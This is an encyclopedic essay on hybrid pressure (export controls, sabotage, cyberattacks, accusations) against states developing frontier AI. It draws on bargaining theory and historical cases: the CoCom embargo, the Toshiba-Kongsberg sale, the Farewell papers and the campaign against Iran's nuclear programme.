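# Hybrid warfare against a state that develops advanced AI: sanctions, cyberattacks, disinformation and accusations

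## What hybrid pressure is and why a rival's AI lead might provoke it

Hybrid warfare is a loose term for hostile acts, short of open war, that one state uses to weaken or pressure another. These include trade bans, hacking, sabotage, covert propaganda and public accusations. States often combine several of them and often deny their part. Technology has been a target since the early Cold War, when Western governments began to withhold advanced goods from the Soviet Union. The newest target is frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some researchers and company heads expect such models to shift the balance of power between states. A state that expects this shift to weaken it has a reason to interfere early, and a state that is ahead also has reasons to use the same tools.

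### A term that changed its meaning

The term first described fighting on the battlefield. In *Conflict in the 21st Century*, a study written with the US Marine Corps in mind, Frank Hoffman (2007) used "hybrid wars" for conflicts in which one opponent mixes conventional weapons, guerrilla tactics, terrorism and crime in the same place, and sometimes within the same unit. His model case was Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that fought Israel in the summer of 2006. The definition doesn't cover export bans or fake news sites, as Hoffman pointed out in 2014, when people were already stretching the term to include both.

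Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 led NATO and the European Union to use the word "hybrid" for a much wider set of acts, most of them not military. The current list in NATO's *Countering hybrid threats* includes disinformation, cyberattacks, economic pressure, irregular armed groups and regular troops. In *EU response to hybrid threats*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Tóthová and Engel (2026) describe means that "typically remain below the threshold of armed conflict" and can affect 13 domains, including infrastructure, space, culture and law. The EU's 2016 framework, quoted in Clingendael's *Hybrid threats*, instead set the upper limit at "formally declared warfare". Because states hardly ever declare war now, that definition would cover almost anything.

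Critics have said for years that the concept is too broad to be useful. Defence in Depth's *Hybrid War* (2017) cites the scholar Damien Van Puyvelde, who argues that any threat counts as hybrid if it takes more than one form, so the word no longer helps to tell threats apart. Bahenský (2025), in *Conceptual Quality in Security and Defence Practice*, found that the EU once published three slightly different definitions on a single day. Bahenský's more practical complaint is that people who hear "hybrid war" assume it is a kind of war, with all that follows from being at war, even when the act in question is a customs rule.

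For a rivalry over technology, the narrower term "hybrid measures" is usually enough. It means hostile acts short of open war, whether economic, informational, cyber or legal, which states often combine and often deny. It excludes the use of armed groups and regular troops. Unlike official usage, this definition doesn't depend on who is acting. NATO counts economic pressure among the threats, while Tóthová and Engel list the EU's own sanctions among the responses. Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that aim to change, punish or weaken a target. The instruments on the two lists overlap, so a definition that covers only the other side's use of them doesn't help in comparing cases, even though the EU may well be right about who started it.

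### Where the law draws its lines

Acts "short of open war" differ widely in legal standing. International lawyers distinguish four classes, and Nicaragua's case against the United States, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986, illustrates three.

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. For example, the United States stopped economic aid to Nicaragua in 1981, which was retorsion because no state owes another state aid. Refusing to sell chips is usually retorsion too, unless a treaty guarantees the trade. The International Court of Justice declined to treat American economic pressure on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention, but it found that the full trade embargo of 1985 broke a friendship treaty between the two countries.

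In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state takes in response to another state's illegal act, to make that state stop. In ordinary speech, the word means any retaliation by a state under pressure. A legal countermeasure must be proportionate and may not involve force. In 1978, after France blocked a Pan Am service to Paris, American regulators ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators found that France had broken the two countries' air agreement and that the United States was entitled to respond in kind. A hacked state would find this right harder to invoke, because it first needs attribution, which means establishing who was behind the act and with what certainty.

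Unlawful intervention means coercing another state in a matter it has the right to decide for itself, such as its political system. The International Court of Justice held that American funding of the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, was unlawful intervention but not by itself a use of force. The mining of Nicaragua's harbours in 1984 was a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

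Cyber operations don't fit neatly into these classes. Lawyers commonly ask whether an operation's scale and effects match those of a physical attack. By that test, a hack that burned out a data centre's power supply could plausibly count as force, but one that copied an AI model would not. Covert propaganda is even harder to classify, because lying to a foreign public is not obviously coercion. The political threshold also moves, and the target partly decides afterwards whether an act stayed below it. Since 2016, NATO has publicly held open the possibility that hybrid actions could trigger Article 5, its collective defence clause.

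### What such pressure aims at, and what it can reach

A government may want to change a rival's policy, slow its technology or discredit it. If the aim is to change a policy, the government needs to set a condition for ending the sanction, or the target has nothing to gain by giving in. Slowing a technology doesn't require the target's consent, and the pressure has no natural end date. Discrediting a rival depends on persuading an audience, such as its customers, allies or voters, and can succeed even if the accusation is false. A government that has stated several aims can usually point to one it achieved, but the aims can conflict. For example, a rival that expects a chip ban to stay whatever it does has little reason to negotiate.

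A rival can put pressure on a state's AI development at many points. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that only well-resourced states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants could undertake a first project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks). Those assets are all possible targets, and a fuller list would include some that are harder to observe by satellite.

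| What frontier AI needs | Why it is exposed | Pressure that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A handful of firms design and make the most advanced ones | Export controls (legal bans or licence requirements on sales abroad); sabotage of plants or shipments |
| Compute, the processing power to train and run models | It sits in large data centres, and some customers rent it across borders | Limits on foreign customers; cyberattacks; physical sabotage |
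| Electricity | The largest sites draw as much as a city | Attacks on the grid; denial of equipment; campaigns against new power lines |
| Minerals | One country may dominate the mining or refining | Export licences and bans |
| Staff | Few people have trained a frontier model | Visa and travel limits; recruitment; prosecution; threats |
| Model secrecy | Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model | Theft; distillation (training one model on the answers of another) |
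| Public consent | Sites need permits, and companies need trust | Influence operations (coordinated attempts to sway a foreign public, usually with a hidden sponsor); accusations of theft or danger |

How quickly a loss is felt depends on the input. A chip ban leaves the rival with the chips it already owns, so the effect builds over years. A power failure stops work the same day, but only until the operator repairs the line. Stealing a model narrows the victim's lead without slowing its work, and that may be just as good for a trailing state.

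Several of these inputs depend on a chokepoint, a good or service that many need and few supply. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why global networks produce so many chokepoints. Banks, internet firms and manufacturers save money by connecting through whichever hub already has the most connections, so over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can deny rivals access and watch what passes through. Farrell and Newman called this "weaponized interdependence".

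Their main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send each other payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under European rules that American pressure had helped bring about. Cutting banks off weakens surveillance, because a bank without access sends no more messages to read, and other states that see this start looking for another route. A government faces the same choice when a cloud company reports on its foreign AI customers and could also be ordered to drop them.

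Control of hubs mostly favours the leading state, which tends to have the firms that others depend on. That state aims to preserve its lead, and export controls are the obvious tool. A trailing state has fewer hubs, but it may control a mineral or have a large market, and it can use sabotage, theft and covert persuasion at modest cost. These methods are not limited to one kind of regime. NATO accuses China of seeking control over key technologies and strategic materials, while Havlicek, Salvo and Freytag von Loringhoven (2026), in *No time to lose*, call on democracies to build their own hybrid toolkit and to map their adversaries' pressure points to exploit them.

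Some third states control technology that the competitors need. The only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines is Dutch, so an American ban on such machines depends on a decision by the Dutch government. Other third states have a stake in the outcome. Katzke and Futerman name Russia, along with China, as a nuclear power that might see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, because such a system might be able to disable its nuclear deterrent.

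### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Fear of a rival's lead does not by itself explain hostile action. Both sides lose from pressure and lose far more from war, so they should do better by agreeing to the outcome a fight would have produced, without the destruction. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard explanation of why they don't. One obstacle is private information, because each side knows its own strength and has reasons to bluff about it. The other is the commitment problem, which matters more here and remains even when both sides know everything.

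A rising state that wants to avoid war now with a rival that is still its equal offers generous terms for the future. But once it has grown stronger, it can demand better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. The rival foresees this, and on Fearon's account it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Germany and Austria-Hungary watched Russian power grow, and Russia might have wished to promise moderation in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the resulting temptation as "better now than later".

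Fearon also gives the condition in symbols. Let *p₁* be the rising state's chance of winning a war today and *p₂* its higher chance tomorrow. Let *c* be the rival's cost of fighting, and let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to this one. Suppose the rising state hands over everything in dispute today, which is the most it can do. The rival still prefers war if

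*δp₂* − *p₁* > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

For patient states, *δ* is close to 1 and the right-hand side almost vanishes, because a one-off loss is small compared with an endless future. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. If the rising state's chance of winning grows by *Δ*, patient states then fight when *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If that chance jumps from 50 to 80 per cent, the declining side gains from fighting as long as war would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the prize. Powell's general result is that bargaining fails when the shift of power within one period is larger than the surplus saved by avoiding war. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size, so hybrid measures may remove the reason for war if they slow the rise enough.

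Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the argument to an American lead in AI. They see two reasons why a promise not to exploit such a lead would be hard to believe. First, the gains might be so large that any penalty for breaking the promise, such as a damaged reputation, would seem trivial. Second, preferences change. A government that means its promise today can lose an election, or can come to want dominance once it is within reach. It doesn't help much that the laboratories are private companies, because Chinese military researchers, on the evidence that Patell and Guest cite, treated the Go-playing program of Google's DeepMind as a sign of American state power.

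How much of this applies to AI depends on what governments believe. Nobody knows whether any AI system could give a state lasting superiority over nuclear-armed rivals. Patell and Guest think this uncertainty helps, because a rival that is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, or whether it would last needs much less reassurance than the theory alone implies. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that thinks it can still win the race has less reason to sabotage it. The risk would then be greatest from a state that takes the technology seriously and has concluded it is losing.

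Researchers disagree about how likely such a state is to attack. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* calls the risk significant. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, instead sets out the variables on which the risk depends. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, includes a debate about whether the greater danger lies in the race or in the ambiguous years before anyone has a machine with general human abilities. Hybrid measures suit those years because a government can use them without first deciding that the threat justifies a war.

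### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 100 in proportion to their power. Today each gets 50. After the rival advances in AI, it will get 80 and the other state will get 20. The other state cannot prevent this by negotiation, for the reason just given. It has three options.

If the state that expects to fall behind waits, it gets 20. If it goes to war now, while the sides are equal, it can expect 50 minus its losses from the war. Or it can take a hybrid measure, such as a covert campaign that slows the rival enough to hold the split at 40 to 60. If the campaign uses up 5, the state is left with 35.

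The hybrid measure beats war whenever war costs more than 15, because 50 minus 15 is 35. It beats waiting by 15, so it stops being worthwhile once the rival's retaliation costs more than 15. What the option does to the overall amount of conflict is less obvious:

| Cost of war to the weaker side | Best choice without a hybrid option | Best choice with it, if nobody retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | War | War |
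| 15 to 30 | War | Hybrid measure |
| Over 30 | Wait | Hybrid measure |

The hybrid measure replaces a war in the middle row, but in the bottom row it adds hostility where there would otherwise have been grudging acceptance. War between nuclear powers surely belongs in the bottom row, which suggests that cheap, deniable tools will mostly add hostility to the AI rivalry. This deduction rests on invented numbers, but Katzke and Futerman have a similar worry. They expect the availability of non-nuclear attacks to make a strike on AI infrastructure more likely, because the attacker can hope for a milder response.

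If the rival can retaliate with damage worth 10, the hybrid measure brings 25 and beats war only when the loss from war exceeds 25. The rival would therefore like to threaten at least 15 in advance. Deterring the measure would spare the rival a loss of 20, but once the damage is done, retaliating only adds to its losses, so the threat may not be credible. A promise to hold back has the same problem. Threats can also help the weaker side, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that rivals deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, relies on that possibility.

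The model assumes that the campaign works, but sanctions, hacks and propaganda often fail. It also treats the target as passive, whereas a real target finds new suppliers, hides its project and may speed up. Patell and Guest note that a frightened government may develop AI more recklessly to keep pace. The model also ignores the risk that a victim will blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. Finally, it assumes that both sides know the numbers. In Schram's *When Deterrence Fails*, the rising state does not know how capable its rival is of such low-level harassment, so it cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking some. Schram finds that a better capacity for harassment can lead the rising state to respond in ways that make matters worse.

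The prize also need not be fixed, since trade and shared research can make it larger and pressure can shrink it for everyone. A rising state can also make itself safer by limiting its own strength. Fearon observes that under the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which made a preventive war less attractive. What the equivalent would be for AI is an open question, since the source of strength is partly a file that anyone can copy.

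The declining side in the example could also be the leader, if it expects its rival to catch up. Suppose the split is 80 to 20 in the leader's favour today and will be 50 to 50 once the rival has closed the gap, but an export ban that costs the leader 5 would hold it at 70 to 30. The leader gets 50 by waiting, 65 with the ban, or 80 minus the cost of a war by fighting. Both thresholds are again 15.

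## The Western technology embargo against the Soviet Union, 1949–1994

For more than four decades, the United States and its allies used export bans to protect their technological lead over the Soviet Union. They coordinated the bans through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). They needed the lead because, by the early 1950s, NATO governments had given up on matching the Soviet bloc in soldiers and tanks and decided to rely on better weapons instead. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, argue that this decision meant the alliance had to keep inventing and to stop the Soviet bloc from buying its inventions.

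### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953. Spain and Australia joined later, bringing the total to 17. Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral and made some of the restricted goods, did not join but cooperated informally.

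CoCom was not based on a treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. Secrecy helped CoCom survive. West German officials told the agency that it would probably collapse if national parliaments had to vote on it.

Members worked from three lists: munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" goods). Hardly anyone disputed the ban on weapons or reactors, so most of the arguments concerned the industrial list, which had three grades. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods without permission. They could sell a second group up to a fixed quantity, and a third group in any quantity if they reported the sales and monitored how buyers used the goods. By one estimate, the embargo list grew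 from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 and later settled at around 150.

A firm that wanted to sell a banned item asked its own government for an exception. If the government agreed, it took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting, where a single objection could block it. Members turned down only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, yet about half of all requests were for sales by American companies, mostly because they were the preferred suppliers of computers.

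The same rule applied to taking goods off the list. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study by a panel with access to classified intelligence, found that one country could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the ban. The others then supported it in name but enforced it loosely.

Each member was responsible for enforcing the embargo through its own laws, customs officers and police. In the early years the United States could use aid to press members to comply. In 1949 it gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe came to only $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to any country that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. No president carried out the threat, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

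CoCom could do little about a member that quietly broke its rules, as a case described in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) shows. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because the Soviet Union could get such presses from France. CoCom still rejected the request because France had never admitted to selling any, so the American company lost the order even though the Soviet Union had French presses.

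### What the lists denied

CoCom's industrial list had separate groups for metalworking machinery and electronics. CoCom loosened the controls during the détente of the 1970s, and the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, more than half of it for computers. When one country refused a sale, the order often went to another. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, and a French firm eventually won the contract.

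A 1976 Pentagon advisory report recommended that export controls focus less on finished products such as computers and more on know-how, complete factories and "keystone equipment", meaning the tools needed to manufacture other products. The reason was that one machine that makes chips or cuts metal precisely can turn out thousands of parts. Congress adopted this approach in 1979, and present American chip controls follow the same logic by also covering chipmaking machines.

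After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, CoCom members agreed to stop requesting exceptions for the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration then pushed for tighter controls overall. Members added certain machine tools, chipmaking equipment, robotics, telephone switching equipment and software to the list. They also settled a ten-year argument about computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones. The National Academies panel judged in 1987 that CoCom had become "reasonably effective", though its greatest weakness was still the flow of goods through non-member countries.

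The machine tool rules depended on the number of axes, the independent directions in which a machine can move the cutter or the workpiece. A machine with many axes can carve a complicated curved surface in one operation. CoCom members could not sell the Soviet bloc any computer-controlled machine with three or more axes.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Propeller blades have such surfaces, and badly cut blades make noise that other navies can hear. According to Wrubel, the Soviet Union learned from John Walker, a US Navy man who spied for it, how well the Americans were tracking its submarines by this noise. In 1980 a Soviet trading organisation, Tekmashimport, looked for better machines. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki then approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba.

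The parties signed five contracts in 1981. Toshiba Machine would build four nine-axis MBP-110 milling machines for about $17 million, and the state-owned Norwegian arms company Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk would supply the computers that guided them. C. Itoh, a large Japanese trading house that normally handled Toshiba Machine's exports, arranged the sale, and Wako Koeki collected a finder's fee. To get its export licence, Toshiba Machine described the goods as a simpler two-axis model for an electric power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities a matching story. The machines actually went to a shipyard in the city, where two were in place by December 1983. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) also lists a second sale, of four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, which Toshiba Machine passed off as drilling equipment.

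Engineers travelled back and forth between Japan, Norway and Leningrad for the installation, but Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985. There are two accounts of the discovery, and both may be true. In the Japanese version, the head of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money for his silence, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had deduced the sale from a series of clues. A Detroit newspaper made the sale public in April 1987.

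Officials and politicians claimed that the damage was enormous. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them only from 10. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. King's College London collected other estimates that range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a good way to calculate the cost.

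American officials first blamed the nine-axis machines for the quieter submarines, but later came to think that the Soviet Union had used the five-axis machines for submarines and the larger nine-axis machines for aircraft carriers. Toshiba maintained that similar French equipment was already in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*. Toshiba had an interest in saying so, but a Norwegian police report gave the argument some support. The report named French, West German, Italian and British companies suspected of similar sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Wrubel adds that the Soviet Union had made submarine advances of its own.

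The best evidence of harm comes from the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), whose panel also saw classified material. It reported that the Soviet Union used the machines to mass-produce quiet propellers, which made its vessels substantially harder to detect and track. This finding is probably right, but it doesn't support any of the dollar figures.

Toshiba was punished harshly, though less so in court. Its chairman and president resigned, as did the head of Toshiba Machine. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. In March 1988, a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*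 reported that the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines themselves had run out. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager.

Members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and some proposed banning the group's goods for two to five years. A government paper that the CIA later released argued against automatic trade sanctions because cooperation with Japan and Norway would do more to improve their export controls. Both countries did tighten their controls, and Japan announced that it would increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. In the United States, the affair became public two months after the Academies panel recommended loosening controls among allies, and Wallerstein and Snyder think it ended any serious chance of reform under Reagan.

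### The gas pipeline sanctions of 1981–82

Japan and Norway tightened their controls because they accepted that the sale had been wrong. Allies responded very differently when the United States tried to make them enforce a ban they had never agreed to.

In December 1981 the communist government of Poland imposed martial law to suppress the independent trade union Solidarity. Reagan held Moscow responsible and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The main target was a planned pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, which Washington already disliked because it would make American allies dependent on Soviet gas. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' subsidiaries abroad and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences, so a factory in France could break American law by fulfilling a contract that was legal in France.

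Britain and France used blocking laws, which forbid companies to obey another country's rules on their territory. The French government ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors for the pipeline. When it did, the United States cut it off from American goods. In November 1982, with martial law still in force in Poland, Reagan lifted the sanctions, and the pipeline went ahead.

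The allies had more to lose than the United States. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up under 2 per cent of American exports, but between 2 and 6 per cent of the total trade of the larger West European countries. It didn't help that Reagan, under political pressure at home, had already lifted Carter's embargo on grain, which American farmers wanted to sell. The sanctions' two aims also conflicted, since Moscow had little reason to make concessions over Poland if Washington meant to stop the pipeline anyway.

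European governments objected to the United States applying its law in Europe to pursue a political aim that CoCom had never adopted, not to embargoes in general. The National Academies panel noted that no ally seriously questioned the military danger of selling advanced dual-use technology to the Soviet Union, and CoCom's controls kept getting stricter during the dispute. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the dispute did lasting damage. Other members became suspicious of American motives, and none later agreed to inspect how foreign buyers used dual-use goods or to require permission for resale, as the United States did.

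### The Farewell papers and the alleged pipeline explosion

A more dramatic story holds that faulty software planted by the CIA blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in the same year. Popular accounts tend to combine three claims that are easiest to judge separately.

The best-supported claim is that Western governments obtained the Soviet plan for acquiring Western technology. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel code-named "Farewell", passed some 4,000 documents to French intelligence. Weiss, who had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff and was close to the affair, writes in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that President Mitterrand told Reagan about the source that summer. The Pentagon published material from the papers in 1985, and the Academies panels also relied on them. The papers recorded more than 3,500 requests for hardware and documents that Soviet collectors had satisfied between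 1976 and 1980, and a 1980 budget of well over $1 billion.

The United States reportedly used this shopping list to feed the Soviet Union defective goods. Thomas Reed, another former member of the National Security Council staff, wrote in a 2004 memoir that Reagan approved a CIA plan to do so in January 1982. *Story of Gus Weiss* (2020), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, likewise describes Weiss as the mastermind of a long campaign to feed the Soviet Union technical disinformation. Such an operation would have been an obvious step once the CIA knew what the KGB wanted to steal, and there is no strong reason to doubt that it took place.

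The account of the explosion is disputed. Before Reed's memoir was published, The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported its claim that planted software later set off a huge blast in a Siberian gas pipeline. *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982*, an answer on a question-and-answer site, traces the whole story to Reed and quotes a book on cybercrime that says he relied on a single document. Vasily Pchelintsev, former KGB head in the Siberian region of Tyumen, called the American account "rubbish". He said that there had been an explosion, but that poor construction caused it.

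Pchelintsev was not a neutral witness, since a KGB man might not want to admit that the CIA had fooled his service. But Reed's version also has problems. The export pipeline at the centre of the sanctions dispute was still under construction in 1982, so a gas explosion that year was presumably on another line. Soviet pipelines also exploded without foreign sabotage. In June 1989, gas from a leaking pipeline near Ufa exploded as two passenger trains were passing, killing hundreds of people. An official who knew about the sabotage plan and then heard about an accident could have sincerely believed that the plan had caused it.

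A CIA record of the operation, or a Soviet accident report that mentioned the control software, would help to settle whether sabotaged software caused a Siberian pipeline explosion in 1982. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) reported that its writer had filed freedom of information requests on the subject and was waiting for documents. In 2020, Schneier was still unsure whether there had been a massive explosion at all. Until better sources turn up, the story should not count as evidence that software sabotage worked in 1982.

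### How much of the Soviet computing lag came from the embargo?

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build their main computers as copies of IBM's. Engineers took apart an IBM 360/40 that had reached them through Poland, and later a 370/145, and built a family of large machines called RIAD. The Soviet Agat personal computer was a copy of the Apple II. Compatible machines could run programs that others had already written, but engineers couldn't start copying a machine until it existed. IBM announced its 360 series in 1964, and the copies appeared in the early 1970s, by which time IBM was selling the next series.

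Copying became harder as chips improved. A finished chip doesn't reveal the process that makes it, and National Academies experts concluded in 1987 that taking apart dense semiconductors was generally unproductive. They put the Soviet Union about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology, and thought the gap might be widening, particularly in computing, because Soviet industry depended on outdated Western equipment. The National Academies study of 1991 estimated a gap of at least 5 to 10 years. It also reproduced Pentagon comparisons of 20 military technologies, in which the United States led in 13 in 1986 and 15 in 1990. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, though the Pentagon had little reason to understate what the Soviet Union could do.

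The case for giving the embargo some of the credit rests mostly on the Farewell papers. About 70 per cent of the Western items that Soviet collectors targeted and obtained were under some form of export control. The Soviet Union would not have spent over a billion dollars a year on theft and smuggling if it could have bought these items openly, and smuggled machines usually arrived late and without the maker's engineers. The 1987 panel found that controls slowed the Soviet effort and raised its cost. But the 70 per cent figure can also be read as evidence that the embargo failed, since the Soviet Union did get those items.

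The stronger evidence points to the Soviet economy, where industry had trouble using the technology it already had. In 1991 the National Academies panel wrote that long-standing internal barriers made it hard to spread and apply imported technology, and that the upheaval of Gorbachev's reforms had made these barriers worse. In areas the state prioritized, such as weapons, it could sometimes deploy equipment as modern as the West's despite the embargo. The 1987 panel thought that even with more Western technology, the Soviet bloc was unlikely to close much of the gap as long as the West kept innovating at its existing pace.

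The looser controls of the 1970s are a weak test of the embargo's effect. The Soviet Union did not catch up then either, but the exceptions approved in 1977 were worth only $214 million, very little for an economy of that size. The two causes of the lag, the embargo and the Soviet economy itself, are also not fully separate. If the embargo pushed Soviet planners towards copying, it may have made their industry more dependent on old designs, although the planners still chose to copy. A fair reading is that the Soviet economy accounts for most of the general lag, while the embargo mattered in a narrow range of goods. National Academies experts named advanced chipmaking equipment, very fast computers and extremely precise test instruments among them. The Soviet Union had few other suppliers for such goods, and even a handful of machines could have made a difference.

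A consultant to the 1987 panel estimated that the controls also cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, including American firms' lost sales to other Western countries. Foreign manufacturers had begun to avoid American parts so that American resale rules would not apply to their products.

By then computers were also becoming too common to control. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea were making personal computers that the Soviet Union could buy legally, as long as they contained no controlled American parts. CoCom freed most personal computers in 1990, and a year later the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) warned that trying to control uncontrollable products hurt American firms and made the whole system of export controls less credible. The members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.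 Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia, and no member can veto another's sales.

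## Sanctions, sabotage and accusations against Iran's nuclear programme

The campaign against Iran had a narrower target than CoCom, which kept a long list of goods from an entire bloc. It was aimed at Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but over two decades Iran's opponents used nearly every kind of pressure: public accusations, trade and banking sanctions, malware, assassinations and finally bombs. The case also has unusually good data, because for most of that time inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, counted Iran's centrifuges and measured its uranium every few months.

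Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb needs about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Iran has always said that its programme is civilian, so the dispute was about its intentions as much as its equipment.

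| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | An exile group reveals the enrichment plant at Natanz |
| October 2003 | Iran agrees with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment |
| February 2006 | The IAEA's board reports Iran to the UN Security Council; Iran resumes enrichment |
| 2006–2010 | The Security Council adopts four rounds of sanctions |
| 2007–2010 | The Stuxnet malware attacks Natanz |
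| 2010–2012 | Attackers kill four scientists linked to the programme |
| 2012 | The United States and the EU impose sanctions on Iran's oil and banks |
| July 2015 | Iran and six powers agree to limit enrichment in return for relief from sanctions |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the agreement |
| 2020–2021 | An explosion and a blackout hit Natanz; attackers kill the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
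| June 2025 | Israel and then the United States bomb nuclear sites |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel begin a wider war |

### Accusations that inspectors could check

The exiles who revealed Natanz wanted to bring down the Iranian government, so other governments had reason to be wary of them. Their claim mattered because the IAEA could check it. Inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and over the following months found that Iran had imported uranium and tested centrifuges without telling the agency. Iran replied that it had not yet had to declare the plant, since its agreement with the IAEA then required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. That argument was reasonable for Natanz, but it didn't cover the undeclared imports and tests.

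Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment, which looked like evidence of secret bomb fuel. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan. In 2005 the IAEA concluded that the evidence, on balance, supported this explanation for most of the particles. This finding in Iran's favour made the agency's other findings harder to dismiss as political.

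The most serious accusation, that Iran had worked on a nuclear warhead, rested largely on documents from foreign intelligence agencies. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not see the originals. In November 2011 the IAEA judged the information broadly credible and concluded that Iran had run an organised weapons effort until the end of 2003. EU governments agreed on an oil embargo two months later. The agency's final assessment, in December 2015, was milder than many of the accusations. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and that there were no credible signs of it after 2009.

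Russia and China voted for all four rounds of UN sanctions. They are very unlikely to have done so on the word of an exile group, or of American intelligence agencies that had just been wrong about Iraq's weapons.

In January 2018, Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented it on television that April, eight days before President Trump left the 2015 agreement. Most of the documents were about Iran's old weapons effort, which the IAEA already knew about in outline. But they strengthened the agency's case for visiting undeclared sites, where inspectors found traces of processed uranium that Iran never explained to their satisfaction. Iran said the case relied on Israeli fabrications. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in 20 years.

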